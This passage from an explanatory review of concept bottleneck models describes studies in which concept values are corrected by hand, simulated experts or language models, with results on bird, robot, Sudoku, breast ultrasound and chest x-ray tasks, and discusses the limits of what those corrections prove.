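On SkinCon, corrections raised the average error of the sequential and joint models, regardless of the rule used to choose which concepts to correct. The researchers suspect that leakage and a limited concept list are to blame. When a model relies on the decimals of its concept values, replacing them with a plain yes or no removes information it was using.

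### Correcting an ordinary network

An end-to-end network has no concept values for a person to overwrite. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) presents a three-step method for making such networks correctable.

1. They train a probe q that predicts the concepts from z, the numbers in one of the network's middle layers. This needs only a small set of images with concept labels.
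2. When a person supplies concept values c′, a program searches for a new vector z′ that fits them but stays close to the original. It minimises λL(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′), where L is the probe's error, d is the distance between the two vectors and λ sets the balance.
3. The rest of the network computes its output from z′.

Suppose z is (3, 1) and the probe computes the logit for "black cap" as twice the first number minus 8. The logit is then −2, a clear "no". To raise it to 2, the program changes z to (5, 1). It doesn't change the second number, because that would move z farther from its original value without affecting the logit.

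The output changes only if the later layers use the part of z that the edit changed. On two chest x-ray datasets, corrections did not improve an unmodified network, apparently because its later layers did not use that part. Laguna and colleagues therefore retrained the later layers to give the right output from the edited vectors, and corrections then helped more than they did in a standard CBM.

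The retrained network also did well before any corrections. On MIMIC-CXR, the larger part of the experiment, its AUROC was 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original network and 0.765 for the CBM. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Two features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from it. First, the task was to tell whether an x-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were labels for particular findings, such as a fracture, so a doctor who corrects all of them has nearly answered the question already. Second, the retraining teaches the network to respond to concepts, so the corrections don't show how the original network reached its decisions.

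### What a successful correction proves

If changing "black cap" changes the output, the output depends on the value called "black cap", which a saliency map can't establish. But the correction overwrites the concept predictor's value, so it can't show how the predictor computed it. Correcting a unit that detects cone-shaped bills and never uses the top of the head would change the output just as well.

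Correcting every concept on CUB reduced the species error to 0% in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure*. The voted concept labels determine the species, so an independently trained label predictor could also reach 0% error even if its concept predictor produced random numbers.

A correction does not show that the concept causes the outcome. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling may be a good sign of arthritis in a knee, so correcting the model's value for swelling would improve the predicted grade even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

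Correcting concepts can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the concepts' names, so experiments need controls. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) include one of the few in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model scores an image and a class name on the same list of concepts and picks the class whose scores best match the image's. To simulate corrections, they added a fixed amount to the image's score for every concept labelled as present. For the control, they shuffled the labels so that each image had the same number of raised concepts, but the wrong ones.

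| Dataset | No edit | Matching labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.74% | 87.06% | 81.08% |
| CUB | 76.46% | 83.16% | 53.54% |

The improvement disappears when the labels are shuffled, so it depends on which concepts the edit raises. On CUB, the matching edits fixed 60.67% of the errors but spoiled 9.92% of the answers that had been right, or about one new error for every two fixed. Stronger edits spoiled more correct answers.

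The shuffling control does not rule out the possibility that the labels raised accuracy by hinting at the right answer. Shi and colleagues labelled the training images as VLG-CBM does, searching each one only for concepts listed for its true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, the labels contain such a hint, and shuffling removes it along with the meaning. Giving each photograph the labels of a different photograph of the same class would separate the two effects. If accuracy rose just as much, the hint would explain the gain. The experiment that added phrases to captions had a similar weakness, since the right answer determined which phrase to add.

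### Correctors who make mistakes

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built artificial tasks in which they know the true rule and can vary the source of the corrections. In one task, a model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into "Glorps" and "Drents" by their body parts. The corrections come from the true labels, from a simulated expert that is right 80% of the time on every concept, or from a language model that inspects the picture.

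They also varied the concept list. The "true" list contains exactly the concepts in the rule. The "discovered" list is what an annotator might write after seeing only six of the ten kinds of foot. The table gives the standard bottleneck's accuracy, and "one" means that the corrector could change at most one concept per robot. An ordinary network scored 88%.

| Concept list | No correction | One, perfect | All, perfect | One, 80% expert | All, 80% expert | All, language model |
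|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 88.6% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Discovered | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Discovered, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% | 57.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% | 61.9% | 55.4% | 41.1% |

With the true list, a perfect corrector needs to correct only one concept per robot for the bottleneck model to outperform the ordinary network. The expert who is right 80% of the time also helps, but helps more by correcting one concept than by correcting them all. If the model gets a concept right 95% of the time, letting this expert correct it adds errors. A person should therefore correct only the concepts on which they are more reliable than the model.

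Average reliability isn't enough to identify those concepts. The language model was also right about 80% of the time, but it recovered only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the simulated expert. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot has knees, the concept the bottleneck also got wrong most often. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two correctors' answers about knees, their gains also switched.

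With the discovered list, even perfect corrections left the bottleneck about two points below the ordinary network. Robots whose type of foot wasn't on the list got "no" for every foot concept, and a person can't correct a concept that isn't there. Three other designs that pass extra information to the label predictor didn't beat the ordinary network either.

In the last two rows, even true labels made the model less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own concept values to yes or no before using them for the final prediction. Rounding changed none of the model's answers about the concepts, but accuracy fell by a similar amount because the model had been relying on the exact decimal values. The team saw the same drop on two real datasets.

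A person can also make corrections much less useful by setting rules in advance that seem sensible. Skirzyński and colleagues barred the model from counting knees as evidence against one type of robot, as a developer might after noticing that both types have them. The true weight on knees was negative, so the restriction set it to zero. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, but the gain from correcting every concept shrank from about 8 points to between 1 and 2.

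The second task tests whether concepts reduce how much people need to check. A model decides whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It answers only when it is confident enough to be right 99% of the time and leaves the other boards to a person. The standard bottleneck handled 80% of clearly printed boards alone, compared with 3% for an ordinary network. Having a person check up to three concepts on each remaining board raised the share to 84%. Checking all 27 raised it to 88.5%, but the average work saved fell because many boards still needed a full review afterwards. Sudoku suits this approach unusually well, since a single broken rule makes a board invalid.

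### Studies with people

All of these correction experiments used labels or programs in place of a person. Koh and colleagues note that most of the concept labels in their x-ray data came from a single radiologist, while the grade they tried to predict was closer to a consensus. They take this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that careful human studies would be needed to show it.

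In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiment, volunteers improved accuracy by deleting misleading concepts. They edited a model's rule for a whole class rather than checking the concepts in individual photographs.

People can also use only a limited number of concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2023) found that explanations became much less useful to people beyond about 32 concepts, and the usual CUB model has 112 concepts. A rule that picks out a few concepts to check is therefore nearly necessary, and the partial corrections that worry Verghese and colleagues are normal.

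Other researchers ask people which explanation they prefer. Shi and colleagues showed participants ImageNet photographs with the correct class and the top five concepts from two models. When Shi and colleagues' model had been trained on ImageNet, participants found its concepts more relevant to the image about 65% of the time. Since participants already knew the correct class, the study can't show whether the concepts would help anyone identify the class or notice that the model was wrong.

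### Breast ultrasound and chest x-rays

Arguments for correctable models usually use medicine as the example, because radiologists already describe images in standard terms. Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, used 8,854 images from 994 women. Their model outlines a lesion, classifies five of its properties, such as shape and margin, and uses these to predict whether it is cancer. The cancer labels came from a tumour registry, so they didn't depend on how a radiologist had read the scan.

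To simulate corrections, Bunnell and colleagues changed only the concepts the model had got wrong. One version raised the probability of the right answer to 0.51, just past the boundary, and the other raised it to 0.99. The table gives the AUROC for cancer.

| Label predictor | No correction | Corrected to 0.51 | Corrected to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Neural network | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
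| Neural network with a side channel | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

The milder correction helped, but the extreme one did harm. Bunnell and colleagues suggest that the label predictor, trained on the model's own soft values, could not handle such extreme ones. This is awkward for clinical use, because a radiologist who is sure that the margin is irregular would reasonably enter 0.99. The gains are also small enough that the uncertainty ranges overlap. With the side channel, the milder correction made no difference, which suggests that the model made little use of the named properties.

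All the corrections came from one radiologist's earlier annotations, and no clinician used the model. A second radiologist read some of the same images, and the two agreed well on the lesion's margin (0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly on the appearance of the tissue behind it (0.31). The "true" value used in a correction would therefore depend on which radiologist read the scan.

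In Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, the expert's contribution comes before training. A radiologist marked how strongly each of 11 findings is linked to each of six diagnoses. An enlarged heart, for example, has a strong link to cardiac failure and none to pneumonia. The model uses these links in the direction in which disease works, from diagnosis to finding. The probability of finding k, given the diseases present, is

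1 − (1 − λₖ) Π(1 − ηⱼₖ),

where ηⱼₖ is the strength of the link from disease j, the product runs over the diseases present, and λₖ allows for findings with no listed cause. Bayes' rule then turns the predicted findings into probabilities for the diagnoses.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10% of patients have cardiac failure, the link to an enlarged heart is 0.7, and λ is 0.1. Ignoring the other findings, the probability of an enlarged heart is 1 − (0.9 × 0.3) = 0.73 with cardiac failure and 0.1 without it. If a doctor corrected "enlarged heart" from absent to present, the probability of cardiac failure would rise from 3% to 45%. The doctor could check each step of that calculation. Because the radiologist left out implausible links, correcting a finding can't directly support an unrelated diagnosis.

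The model's average AUROC was 0.797, compared with 0.763 when it learned the links from data alone and 0.683 for an ordinary network. Part of the advantage may reflect how radiologists word their reports, because Rafferty and colleagues extracted both the findings and the diagnoses from the same written reports using lists of phrases. They measured the accuracy of the diagnoses and findings, how well the explanations matched the findings in the reports, and how closely the learned links matched the radiologist's. Their evaluation did not include doctors correcting findings or making decisions with the model's help.
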